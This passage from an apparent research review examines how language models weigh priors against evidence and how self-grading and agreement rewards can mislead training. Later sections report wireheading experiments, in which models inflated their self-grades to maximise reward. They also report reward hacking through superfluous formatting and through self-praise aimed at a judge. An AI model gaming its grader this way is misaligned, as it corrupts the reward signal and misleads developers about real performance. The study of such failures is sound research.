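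All the fitted weights in the main experiment were below 1, for both text and images. Weights below 1 can mean that models underweight evidence, but noise in a measurement also pulls its fitted weight toward zero. When Barua and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, which are less noisy, the image weights rose to between about 0.84 and 1.16. The text weights of Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash stayed low, at 0.55 to 0.74, so those two models do seem to underweight text.

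Bayes' rule also requires the prior to have a coefficient of 1. When the researchers let the coefficient vary, it was between 1.01 and 1.19 in three models but 0.53 to 0.66 in Qwen3.5-4B. That model relied less on what it expected from the question alone than Bayes' rule requires.

### Models against an ideal observer

A conflict between sources can show whether a model uses them well only if the task has a correct answer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an experiment with such a task. Six open models estimated the position of a red marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1. The image showed the marker as a blob, with six levels of blur and noise. A sentence gave the position either exactly or as a range, with six levels of precision. On conflict trials, the two sources differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

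The experimenters first measured each model's errors with the image alone. They used these to calculate how much weight an ideal observer, equally accurate at reading the image, would give it when the sentence was also available. When the sentence gives a range, the calculation differs slightly from the one for two noisy estimates, because the range doesn't make any value inside it more likely than another. If a model reads the image as 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the sentence gives the range as "between 0.40 and 0.60", the best estimate is about 0.45 rather than the range's midpoint, 0.50.

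All six models gave the image more weight in conditions where the ideal observer would, but they adjusted too little. For every 0.10 increase in the ideal weight, the actual weight rose by about 0.08 in the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, and by about 0.01 in the worst, Phi-4-multimodal. The models' average image weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal values ranged from 0.15 to 0.54.

Between 39% and 78% of answers repeated the midpoint of the range stated in the sentence. An average image weight of 0.3 may therefore mean that a model copied the midpoint on most trials and used the image on the rest, instead of combining the two on each trial. Ernst and Banks could rule out this kind of switching in people.

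When the experimenters removed the ruler, the image became less precise but was still informative. Five of the six models gave the image almost no weight, averaging 0.00 to 0.07 where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. But given a clean image and a sentence stating the exact position, Qwen3-VL-32B put too much weight on the image (70%).

A second experiment used an expectation in place of the sentence. The experimenters recolored objects in photographs, for instance making a banana purple, and drew a box around them. They then asked either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" On clean images, naming the object lowered the probability of the color shown by 4 to 9 percentage points, a statistically clear effect in five of the six models. For things with no typical color, such as cups and cars, naming the object either made no difference or raised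 that probability slightly. The models still reported the altered color on 64–79% of clean images.

These figures probably understate the influence of the prior. The model can recognize the banana in the image whichever question it receives, so the comparison measures only the added effect of the word. The comparison also cannot show whether the prior's influence was too strong. The experimenters tried to calculate an ideal answer from each model's own prior and its reading of the image, but they did not use the calculation because it missed by up to 32 percentage points even for objects with no typical color, where a prior should not matter.

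### Accurate models that combine sources badly

A model can be accurate with each source of evidence on its own and still combine them poorly. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested nine models on their benchmark, BayesBench. Its tasks include locating a marker on a line, comparing the lengths of two lines and estimating the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. Each of these comes as text, an image or both. The benchmark compares a model's error when it has both inputs with the error of an average of its text-only and image-only answers, weighted by their reliability.

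GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but did badly in this comparison. On the path task, its error was about 0.01 with text and 0.2 with the image, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. If the two errors are independent, the human formula gives the image a weight of only about 0.0025. Raising that weight to 0.05 would increase the error of the combined answer by nearly 40%. The model did not reduce the image's influence enough, which made its answers less accurate.

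Llama-4 Maverick, by contrast, beat the weighted average. The average is the best *linear* combination, so a model that combines its inputs more flexibly can do better. A flexible statistical method did predict Llama-4 Maverick's combined answers better than any weighted average. Alternatively, the text might help the model read the image more accurately, which the separate tests would miss.

The benchmark also tests how models use a prior. The models saw their previous trials, so they could learn what range of values to expect, and their estimates tended to drift toward the middle of that range, as people's do. Ma and colleagues then blurred the images, supplied a longer history or told the model that its observations were noisy. Each change should make an ideal observer rely more on the prior, or at least no less. The score covers five such changes in three tasks and can range from −15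 to +15. GPT-5 Mini scored highest, at 11.9, followed by Llama-4 Maverick at 10.9, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.7.

GPT-5 Mini thus usually moved in the right direction, even though it combined text and images inefficiently. The score ignores the size of each change, and a model that does not change its reliance on the prior at all still gets full marks for that item. The score is therefore a weak test of whether a model gives its prior the right weight.

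### Credibility and independence in written sources

The reliability of a written claim often depends on who made it rather than on how clearly it reads. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) isolates the effect of the source by pairing conflicting, equally plausible facts and varying the kind of source, such as a newspaper, a government body or social media. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) cites a finding that models prefer institutional sources, but that this preference can reverse when a less credible source repeats its claim.

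A model may correctly identify the more reliable source and still not favor that source's claim. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed. In one test, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record. Separately, they asked which claim the model supported, then swapped the two records to see how often its choice changed.

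They did not define a correct choice because the dispute remains unresolved. But if we take the records at face value and the two claims start out equally likely, the better source's claim is seven times as likely as the other. An observer who always picked the more likely claim would switch every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. The last column of the table shows a different effect, which is how far choices moved when reports came from separate original records instead of a shared one.

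| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |

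All six models could identify the better source almost perfectly, but their use of that knowledge ranged from none to complete. The table also doesn't measure a fixed trait of each model. In a simpler comparison, with two speakers who shared one record or had separate ones, GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by 42 points. Changing the order of the reports in the text, which was irrelevant, moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, even though the timing of the events stayed the same.

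Simple prompt changes reversed some of the neglect in Qwen3.5-27B. Restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping records from 1 to 26 points. Organizing those facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point under every version of the prompt.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes speech models that similarly fail to use information they contain. In one test, a male voice says "being female, I feel empowered." Across 2,000 such clips, 12 models gave the answer suggested by the words 64% of the time, even though researchers could still detect information about the voice inside the models.

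A model also has to know whether the reports it weighs are independent. Suppose each report is right 65% of the time and the two possible answers start out equally likely. Three agreeing reports with independent errors make their answer 86% likely, while three copies of one report leave it at 65%. Similar wording is a poor way to identify copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* found that standard measures of textual similarity rate an independent report of an event nearly as close to the original report as a rewrite of it.

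A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this instruction on problems with exact answers. Two sources each made three reports, and the prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from the same source depended on each other. Reports from the same source ranged from copies to reports with independent errors. When the errors were independent, counting only one report per source threw away good evidence.

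In that second case, the instruction made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol worse. Both followed it almost exactly, and the average squared distance between their probabilities and the correct ones rose by 0.044. Applying the instruction to answers that were already correct would add the same amount of error, so both models must have combined the reports almost perfectly before they received it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when errors were independent, but better when the reports were copies, which suggests it had been counting copies as separate evidence. Since the prompt supplied all the reliabilities, the experiment tests whether a model can combine known quantities, not whether it can judge how much to trust a source.

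### Irrelevant passages

An irrelevant passage should have no weight. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) reports older experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were given science questions with passages that belonged to other questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67% with no passage to 53%, and its average stated confidence fell from 85% to 71%. GPT-4o's accuracy, measured on a sample of 200 questions, fell only from 73% to 70%. Passages from an entirely different field did less harm, perhaps because the models could more easily tell that they were irrelevant.

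The same models were hard to mislead when the correct passage was present. When Kim and colleagues added sentences that contradicted part of it, GPT-4o still answered 90.5% of questions correctly, down from 91.5% with the original passage. The researchers suggest that models favor statements that fit their stored knowledge. If so, the prior affects which evidence a model uses as well as the answer it starts from. Attributing a passage to a more authoritative source raised the models' stated confidence but did not reliably improve their accuracy.

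### When another source proposes an answer

Sometimes the evidence is itself a proposed answer, for instance from a calculator or another model. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied such proposals in 12 models and more than ten million trials. They describe the result with an equation much like that of Barua and colleagues, except that the weight is on the prior:

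$$s = w\,\pi_0 + \phi$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the log-odds the model gave the proposed answer, against some alternative, before it saw the proposal, and $\phi$ is the influence of the proposal itself. An ideal observer has $w = 1$. On arithmetic problems, all nine models with a reported value had $w$ between 0.20 and 0.65.

These models therefore gave too little weight to their own priors. Suppose a model favors its own answer by 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20, and a tool's proposal shifts the log-odds by 1.5 toward another answer. An ideal observer would keep its own answer, with a probability of 67%. If the model gives its prior a weight of 0.4, the prior contributes only 0.88, and the probability of the model's own answer drops to 35%. The models gave their priors more weight when a user proposed the other answer than when a tool proposed the same value.

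The strength of the push should depend on the source's typical mistakes as well as its accuracy. Suppose a source gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct value is 127. If the source is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 100 wrong values, the push toward 137 should be $\ln 9 + \ln 100$, or about 6.8. If half of its errors on this problem are 137, the push should be only $\ln 9 + \ln 2$, or about 2.9. Kawada and Kellis found that a source does more damage when it repeats errors that the model already tends to make. The source's answer then seems to confirm the model's expectation, although both may come from the same mistake.

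On some logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93–100% of the time when solving the problem.

The low prior weights seem to conflict with the coefficients near 1 that Barua and colleagues found in three models, but the two methods would record the same behavior differently. Suppose a model's prior is +2, and the model halves it after reading a passage that carries no information. Barua and colleagues would subtract the full prior from the new value of +1 and get text evidence of −1. Their method would count the weakening of the prior as evidence against it, so the prior's coefficient could still be near 1. The tasks and models also differ, so this may not be the whole explanation.

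Together, the experiments do not show that models generally favor expectations over evidence. Models usually shift toward the more reliable source when the input shows which source that is, but how far they shift varies with the model and the kind of evidence. Training that strengthens the prior could therefore worsen one model's over-reliance on its prior and partly correct another's under-reliance.

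Most of the models with fitted weights are small and open. Barua and colleagues studied models with roughly 3 to 12 billion parameters, including three larger ones on which they repeated the analysis and found similar results. The largest model in the ruler experiment has 32 billion. Fitting the log-odds equation requires the probabilities of specific answers, which developers of closed models often do not provide. The results for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 come from text alone, so they do not show how the strongest current models weigh a picture against an expectation.

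## When the model writes its own grade

A model that grades its own answer uses the same prior to answer and to grade. If the evidence has too little influence on the grade, training can push the model toward its prior, even if it weighed the evidence correctly when it answered.

### How a grade can count the prior twice

Suppose a question about an image has two possible answers, one true and one false. The policy's prior log-odds for the true answer are −2, a probability of 12%. The image contributes +3. The policy combines the two correctly, so its final log-odds are +1 and it gives the true answer 73% of the time.

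A training procedure samples answers from the policy and has a grader estimate the probability that each is correct. It keeps each answer with that probability, then trains the policy to reproduce the mix of kept answers. This multiplies the policy's odds by the grader's odds, so their log-odds add.

A grader that uses only the prior gives the true answer a 12% chance of being correct and the false one 88%. Out of 100 answers, 73 are true and 27 are false. The procedure keeps about 9 of the true ones and 24 of the false ones, so the true answer's share falls from 73% to 27%. If the grader rereads the image and weighs it correctly, the procedure keeps about 53 true answers and 7 false ones, and the share rises to 88%.

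| Grader | Grader's log-odds | Policy's log-odds after training | Probability of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the prior | −2 | −1 | 27% |
| Gives the image half its proper weight | −0.5 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Gives every answer the same grade | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| Rereads the image and weighs it correctly | +1 | +2 | 88% |

With the prior-only grader, the total is −2 + 3 − 2, which includes the prior twice and the image once. In this example, training makes the policy worse unless the grader gives the image at least two-thirds of its proper weight.

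Rereading the image also makes the policy more confident than the evidence justifies, because it counts both the prior and the image twice. This helps here only because the policy already favored the true answer. If the image had contributed only +1, the policy would have given the true answer 27% of the time, and the same careful grader would have lowered this to 12%. A second reading adds information only if it can avoid some of the mistakes of the first.

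This illustration assumes that the grader and the policy have exactly the same prior, that the prior and the image are independent, and that the policy learns the kept answers perfectly. Reinforcement learning would give the same result if the reward were the logarithm of the grader's probability and the penalty for drifting from the original policy had a coefficient of 1. Halving that coefficient would double the weight of the grader's log-odds, and the prior-only grader would then reduce the true answer's probability to 5%.

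### Graders that override a reference answer

Showing the grader the correct answer may not be enough of a safeguard, because a reference answer is also evidence, and a grader can give it too little weight. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by replacing reference answers with wrong ones. The questions came from NaturalQuestions-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change.

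The researchers replaced the reference answers in two main ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a question about a goalkeeper might get the name of someone who never played football. A plausible swap used a wrong but believable answer written by GPT-5, such as a different goalkeeper. The researchers kept only replacements that all 13 judges marked wrong. For each question, they also wrote one sentence giving the real answer and another giving the replacement. Each judge graded both sentences, first against the original reference and then against the replacement.

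The task was to decide whether a sentence matched the supplied reference, so the judge's own view of the answer should not have mattered. On SciQ, GPT-4o was right 98.5% of the time with the original references, 77.1% with plausible swaps and 49.8% with random swaps. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset. With random swaps on SciQ, Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while a version trained to reason before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%.

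Judges with accuracy near 50% can behave quite differently. The table shows how often several judges accepted each sentence when SciQ references were randomly swapped. A perfect judge would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

| Judge | Accepted the answer that matched the reference | Accepted the real answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | +90.6 points |
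| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 94.4% | 25.4% | +69.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 92.7% | 76.0% | +16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | −0.5 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% | −1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | −29.8 points |

A judge that graded entirely from its prior would usually accept the real answer and reject the match, so its accuracy would be close to zero. GPT-4o instead rejected almost everything, apparently because neither sentence agreed with both the reference and its stored knowledge. The small reasoning model usually accepted both.

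Training responds to the difference between answers, so the last column indicates what would happen if these verdicts were rewards. GPT-4o's verdicts would provide almost no signal in favor of the reference, and Qwen2.5-72B's would push the policy away from it. The references in this experiment are false, so that push would be toward the truth. But if the same judge had a firm false belief and the reference were correct, the same behavior would reinforce the false belief.

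Lee and colleagues also ran a control to check that the judges could do the matching task. They took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the replacement. On NaturalQuestions-Open, accuracy was nearly the same with the original and replacement references. The judges could therefore follow the grading procedure when the replacement agreed with their own answers.

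The control is less decisive than it looks, though, because the original reference contradicted the judge on these questions and this also did little harm. Disagreement with the reference alone may not be enough to cause the failure. The judges had got these questions wrong, so they may have had little confidence in their answers, and some pairs of answers were close in meaning, such as "separationism" and "secularism".

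Other results also suggest that the strength of the prior matters. Judges did worse when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. They lost little accuracy on facts that change quickly, about which their stored knowledge is probably weaker, and more on facts that never change.

The instructions defined a correct answer as one that matched the reference, so the judge should have applied that standard even to an absurd reference. By the reliability rule, a reference that names a non-footballer as a famous goalkeeper probably contains an error, which would be a good reason to flag the item. Silently substituting a different standard also causes a problem in training, because the developer sees only a low reward.

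Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not solve the problem. Their evidence supports this when capacity means parameter count and the model answers without reasoning first. With random swaps on NaturalQuestions-Open, Qwen2.5 lost 23.7 points at 7 billion parameters, 30.4 at 32 billion and 24.2 at 72 billion. But GPT-5 barely failed, and size made a large difference among the reasoning models, where the 4-billion-parameter version lost 40.0 points on SciQ and the 30-billion one lost 13.8. The conclusion therefore seems too broad, and the problem is probably much smaller in today's strongest models, at least when the reference is a short, unambiguous answer.

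Telling a model to reason did not have the same effect as training it to. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its loss on SciQ rose from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps, though it fell from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible swaps. They read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had rejected the reference because of its stored knowledge. In one, the reference gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked the sentence that matched the reference as wrong. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to use only the reference helped more, but it still lost 34.1 points.

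### Graders that rule against evidence they have listed

A grader can also read the evidence correctly and still give a verdict that doesn't reflect it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied this in fact-checking. Judges received a claim with evidence that human annotators had collected, and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or insufficient evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models ruled the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

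The dataset labels 150 of the claims as having conflicting evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict on 44 of them and Claude Sonnet 5 on 45, although the prompt told both models not to reduce mixed evidence to one side and gave three examples of the correct label.

In a second version of the task, each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with the list in view. This reduced the number of one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims to 27 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 33 for Claude Sonnet 5. In 18 of those 27 verdicts and 23 of those 33, the judge had listed evidence against its verdict, typically two items. The share was lower for two open models, at 27 of 58 one-sided verdicts and 13 of 37.

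Xu also asked the judges, in a fresh conversation that did not mention a verdict, whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation. For the claims on which they had originally given one-sided verdicts, GPT-5.6 Terra recognized both sides in 29 of 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45, with quotations from each side. On claims where a one-sided verdict was right, they reported two sides only 8% and 12% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the judges had missed the conflict, but it doesn't show that they considered it when choosing the verdict.

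These overrides need not come from a prior about the claim. Xu did not measure what the judges expected before they saw the evidence. The judges also gave one-sided verdicts at broadly similar rates when the evidence was insufficient, which suggests a general reluctance to choose either of the uncommitted labels. A judge can reasonably rule against two weak items if the rest of the evidence is strong, so whether the overrides are errors depends on the dataset's labels, which nobody has independently checked for this category.

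Even so, the result complicates the example of the grader that rereads the image. Rereading helped because the image affected the grade, but a grader can describe the image accurately and still give a grade that doesn't depend on the description.

### Do models favor their own answers?

A self-grading model might also be too generous because it favors answers for being its own, which researchers call *self-preference*. Self-preference is easy to overestimate, since a strong model may rank its own answers first because they are the best.

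Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by holding the answer fixed. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. The researchers compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight favored their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen3.8-27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

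Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked it first, and its bias was a more typical 0.97 places. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen because raw scores depend partly on a judge's strictness, which doesn't affect ranks. Removing the scoring criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Telling judges which model wrote each answer reduced it by about 0.09 places.

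Names therefore can't explain the effect. A simpler possibility is that a model writes answers that fit its own standards and then judges by the same standards. A model that favors thorough answers will write them and also rank them highly. There was no independent measure of medical quality, so the outside judges' ranking isn't necessarily correct.

When answers are objectively right or wrong, much of the apparent self-preference disappears. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how often a judge chose its own inferior answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with an inferior one from another model. If the judge chooses the two inferior answers equally often, it judges that question poorly but doesn't favor itself.

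On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they repeated. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of being the better answer, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The remaining self-preference varied widely. On the same test, it was 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 19.3 for the largest, while GPT-4 voted for its own inferior news summaries *less* often than for other models' inferior summaries. All of these models are several generations old.

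The excess matters most to a developer who wants to compare models fairly, but the total matters more in self-graded training, because the judge grades its own answers and any wrong one it prefers is rewarded, whatever the reason. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong MMLU answers a 65.4% chance of beating correct ones, 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Without that excess, the figure would still be about 42%. Roytburg and colleagues attribute most such votes to uncertainty, because a judge that could not answer a question is often close to guessing when it grades the answers. Guessing adds noise to training, whereas consistently preferring a wrong answer trains the model to give that answer.

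Clear criteria do not always remove the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 judges to check outputs against requirements that a program could also verify. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judges decided whether code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to approve its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models.

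To test whether GPT-5's ratio is high because its rare mistakes are harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues grouped problems by how hard they were to judge. The ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. But GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, right 97% of the time, so a large ratio can reflect a small number of errors. Ten of the 12 judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2. The GPT-5 result is consistent with double counting, since a model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it the same way when checking the code.

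HealthBench grades medical conversations on more subjective criteria. On this benchmark, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, after the researchers adjusted for how strictly it grades in general. Judges from the Llama family showed no such preference there.

A reference answer that leaves little room for interpretation can help prevent favoritism. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles written by people, found that recent judges showed no preference for models of their own family once it had clean reference answers. With an earlier set of fragmentary references, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored related models 1.4 points more generously than two other judges did. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) also found no meaningful favoritism when three models marked short answers about early literacy.

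*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from what the judges scored. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and then all ten scored the choices from 1 to 7. Self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers accounted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores. Because the models had recognizable selection habits, this result suggests that much of the bias found elsewhere depends on the text itself.

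Telling a judge that a selection was its own had a larger effect. Judges scored the same selection about 0.4 points higher when it was labeled "your own selection" than when it was attributed to another language model, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this effect. The wording of a self-grading prompt that asks a model to assess "your answer" may therefore raise the grade. If it raises every grade equally, it doesn't affect training that compares answers with one another, but it could let more answers pass if the procedure accepts every answer above a fixed score.

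### When the grade becomes the reward

So far, the grader has not benefited from giving a high grade. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies what happens when it does. *Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task that should earn it. The term comes from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes instead of seeking food.

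They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. They used three conditions:

- **Control:** the model answers, and an outside measure of accuracy is the reward.
- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades itself, but the outside measure is still the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answers and grades itself, and its grade is the reward.

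The last two conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

Africa and Ting prove that a model in the Selfgrade condition gets the most reward by always giving itself the top grade. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step.

1. The model can write a grade of 1 at every step, whatever its answer. Its total reward is then $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible.
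2. If it instead grades one answer honestly, it expects at most $r_{\text{task}}$ for that step, which is below 1 because its answers are imperfect.
3. Even if it earns the maximum at every later step, its total is at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$.
4. Subtracting this from the first total leaves $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is always positive.

A model whose honest grades average 0.7 gains an average of 0.3 per answer by grading every answer 1. The proof shows which behavior earns the most reward, but not whether training will lead to it. It also doesn't show that answers will get worse, since a model can write a good answer and still give itself the top grade, though the good answer earns no more than a bad one would.

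In the experiment, the models learned to inflate their grades. Inflation, measured as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summarization in the Selfgrade condition. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the Control condition. On movie reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation was about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

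Separating the grade from the reward greatly reduced inflation, but in the Honest condition it was still about 0.55 on summarization. The link between grade and reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation on that task. On the other two tasks, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative.

The remaining 0.55 may exaggerate how overconfident the models were. The experiment measured the accuracy of summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference. A good summary can use different words and score well below 1, so even a fair grade could look inflated. This does not affect the comparison between conditions, which used the same measure. But the experiment is small, with two older models and 500 rounds of training, and its form of manipulation is the simplest possible.

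It also required the update to train the model to write the grade as well as the answer. Many self-rewarding methods don't do this. The procedure that Zhou and colleagues studied trains only on the responses, so raising every grade by the same amount would not change which response the training favors. But the update gives the judge no direct supervision, so the judge may not improve as the responses do. Zhou and colleagues found that the model's written grades disagreed with its implicit preferences, and this disagreement did not shrink on new pairs over three rounds.

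A model that cannot grade itself can still learn to influence the judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on school math problems with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the true answer. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy on new problems peaked early. The model had learned to add superfluous brackets and formatting tags that earned high scores.

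Self-praise can work in the same way. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed its responses met the grading criteria, even when they lacked the required explanation. The judge could reward these claims. The researchers regraded such responses with a judge that had to quote supporting text. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge deliberately biased toward self-praise gave steadily higher rewards, while an unbiased judge's scores stalled or fell.

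### Inflated grades and reliance on a prior

An inflated grade and a grade based on the prior can both reward a wrong answer, but they affect training differently. A grader that gives every answer the same grade cannot favor the prior, because it favors no answer over another. In the earlier example, this grader has log-odds of zero and leaves the true answer at 73%, while the prior-only grader reduces it to 27%.

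Accuracy can still suffer before every grade reaches 1, because an update that rewards a high grade also reinforces the answer that came before it, good or bad. This may be why Llama's summaries were worse in the Selfgrade condition than in the Control condition. Once every grade is 1, the reward equals its running average and the training signal disappears.

The two failures also produce different patterns of scores. If grades have stopped depending on anything, an answer that contradicts the prior gets as high a score as one that agrees with it, and average reward is close to the maximum. With a grader that relies on its prior, the scores still vary and can look normal. They may be accurate on ordinary cases, where the prior is usually right, so a developer who checks only for inflated grades would miss the problem. Removing the incentive to inflate, as in the Honest condition, would not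 fix this reliance on the prior, because a model with nothing to gain from its grade can still sincerely grade "two" as correct for a rickshaw with three tires.

If the reward is instead based on agreement among rollouts, as in majority voting, the model no longer writes a grade that it could inflate. But the answers being counted still come from a policy with the same prior.

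## When the reward is the model's agreement with itself

A model can raise an agreement reward by giving more uniform answers, even if those answers are wrong, but it can't raise the reward by rating its own answers highly.

### The rewards and a worked example

Let $p_a$ be the share of a group's rollouts that gave answer $a$, and let $m$ be the most common answer. For a rollout that gave answer $a_i$, the hard (majority) and soft (frequency) agreement rewards are

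$$r_i^{\text{majority}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_i^{\text{frequency}} = p_{a_i}$$

Suppose that six of ten rollouts share a wrong answer, three are right, and one gives a different wrong answer.

| Answer | Rollouts | Correct reward | Majority reward | Frequency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
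| Right answer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Other wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Average error** | | | **0.9** | **0.58** |

The majority reward is wrong for nine of the ten rollouts, so its average error is 0.9. The frequency reward is off by 0.6 on six rollouts, 0.7 on three and 0.1 on one, so its average error is 0.58.

GRPO's normalization removes much of this difference. Under the majority reward, the common wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.82 and the right answer gets −1.22. Under the frequency reward, they get +0.78 and −0.89. An answer key would have given the right answer +1.53 and each of the two wrong answers −0.65. The frequency reward penalizes the right answer somewhat less than the majority reward does, but it still trains the policy away from it.

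Confidence rewards don't count answers at all. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare several of them. For a rollout of $n$ words, let $q_t$ be the probability that the policy gave to the word it chose at step $t$, and $H_t$ the entropy of its choice at that step. Three of the rewards are

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} q_t, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln q_t, \qquad -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H_t$$

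A fourth, called self-certainty, measures how far the policy's probabilities at each step are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary, and averages this over the rollout.

Each formula can reward something other than a good answer. The product favors short rollouts. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a 20-word rollout gets a reward of 0.12 and a 100-word rollout gets 0.00003. Averages don't penalize length in this way, but repeating a predictable phrase can raise a rollout's average.

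### Why the most common answer wins

He and colleagues analyze an update that maximizes the reward $r$ minus a penalty for drifting from the current policy. If the penalty has coefficient $\beta$, the optimal update multiplies each rollout's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Under the majority reward, this adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds of the majority answer against all others.

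With $\beta = 1$, the common wrong answer in the example rises from 60% to 80% after one such update, 92% after two and 97% after three. The right answer falls from 30% to 15%, 6% and 2%. Real training moves in the same direction but takes only part of each step. If the right answer had started at 60%, it would have risen to 97% by the same arithmetic.

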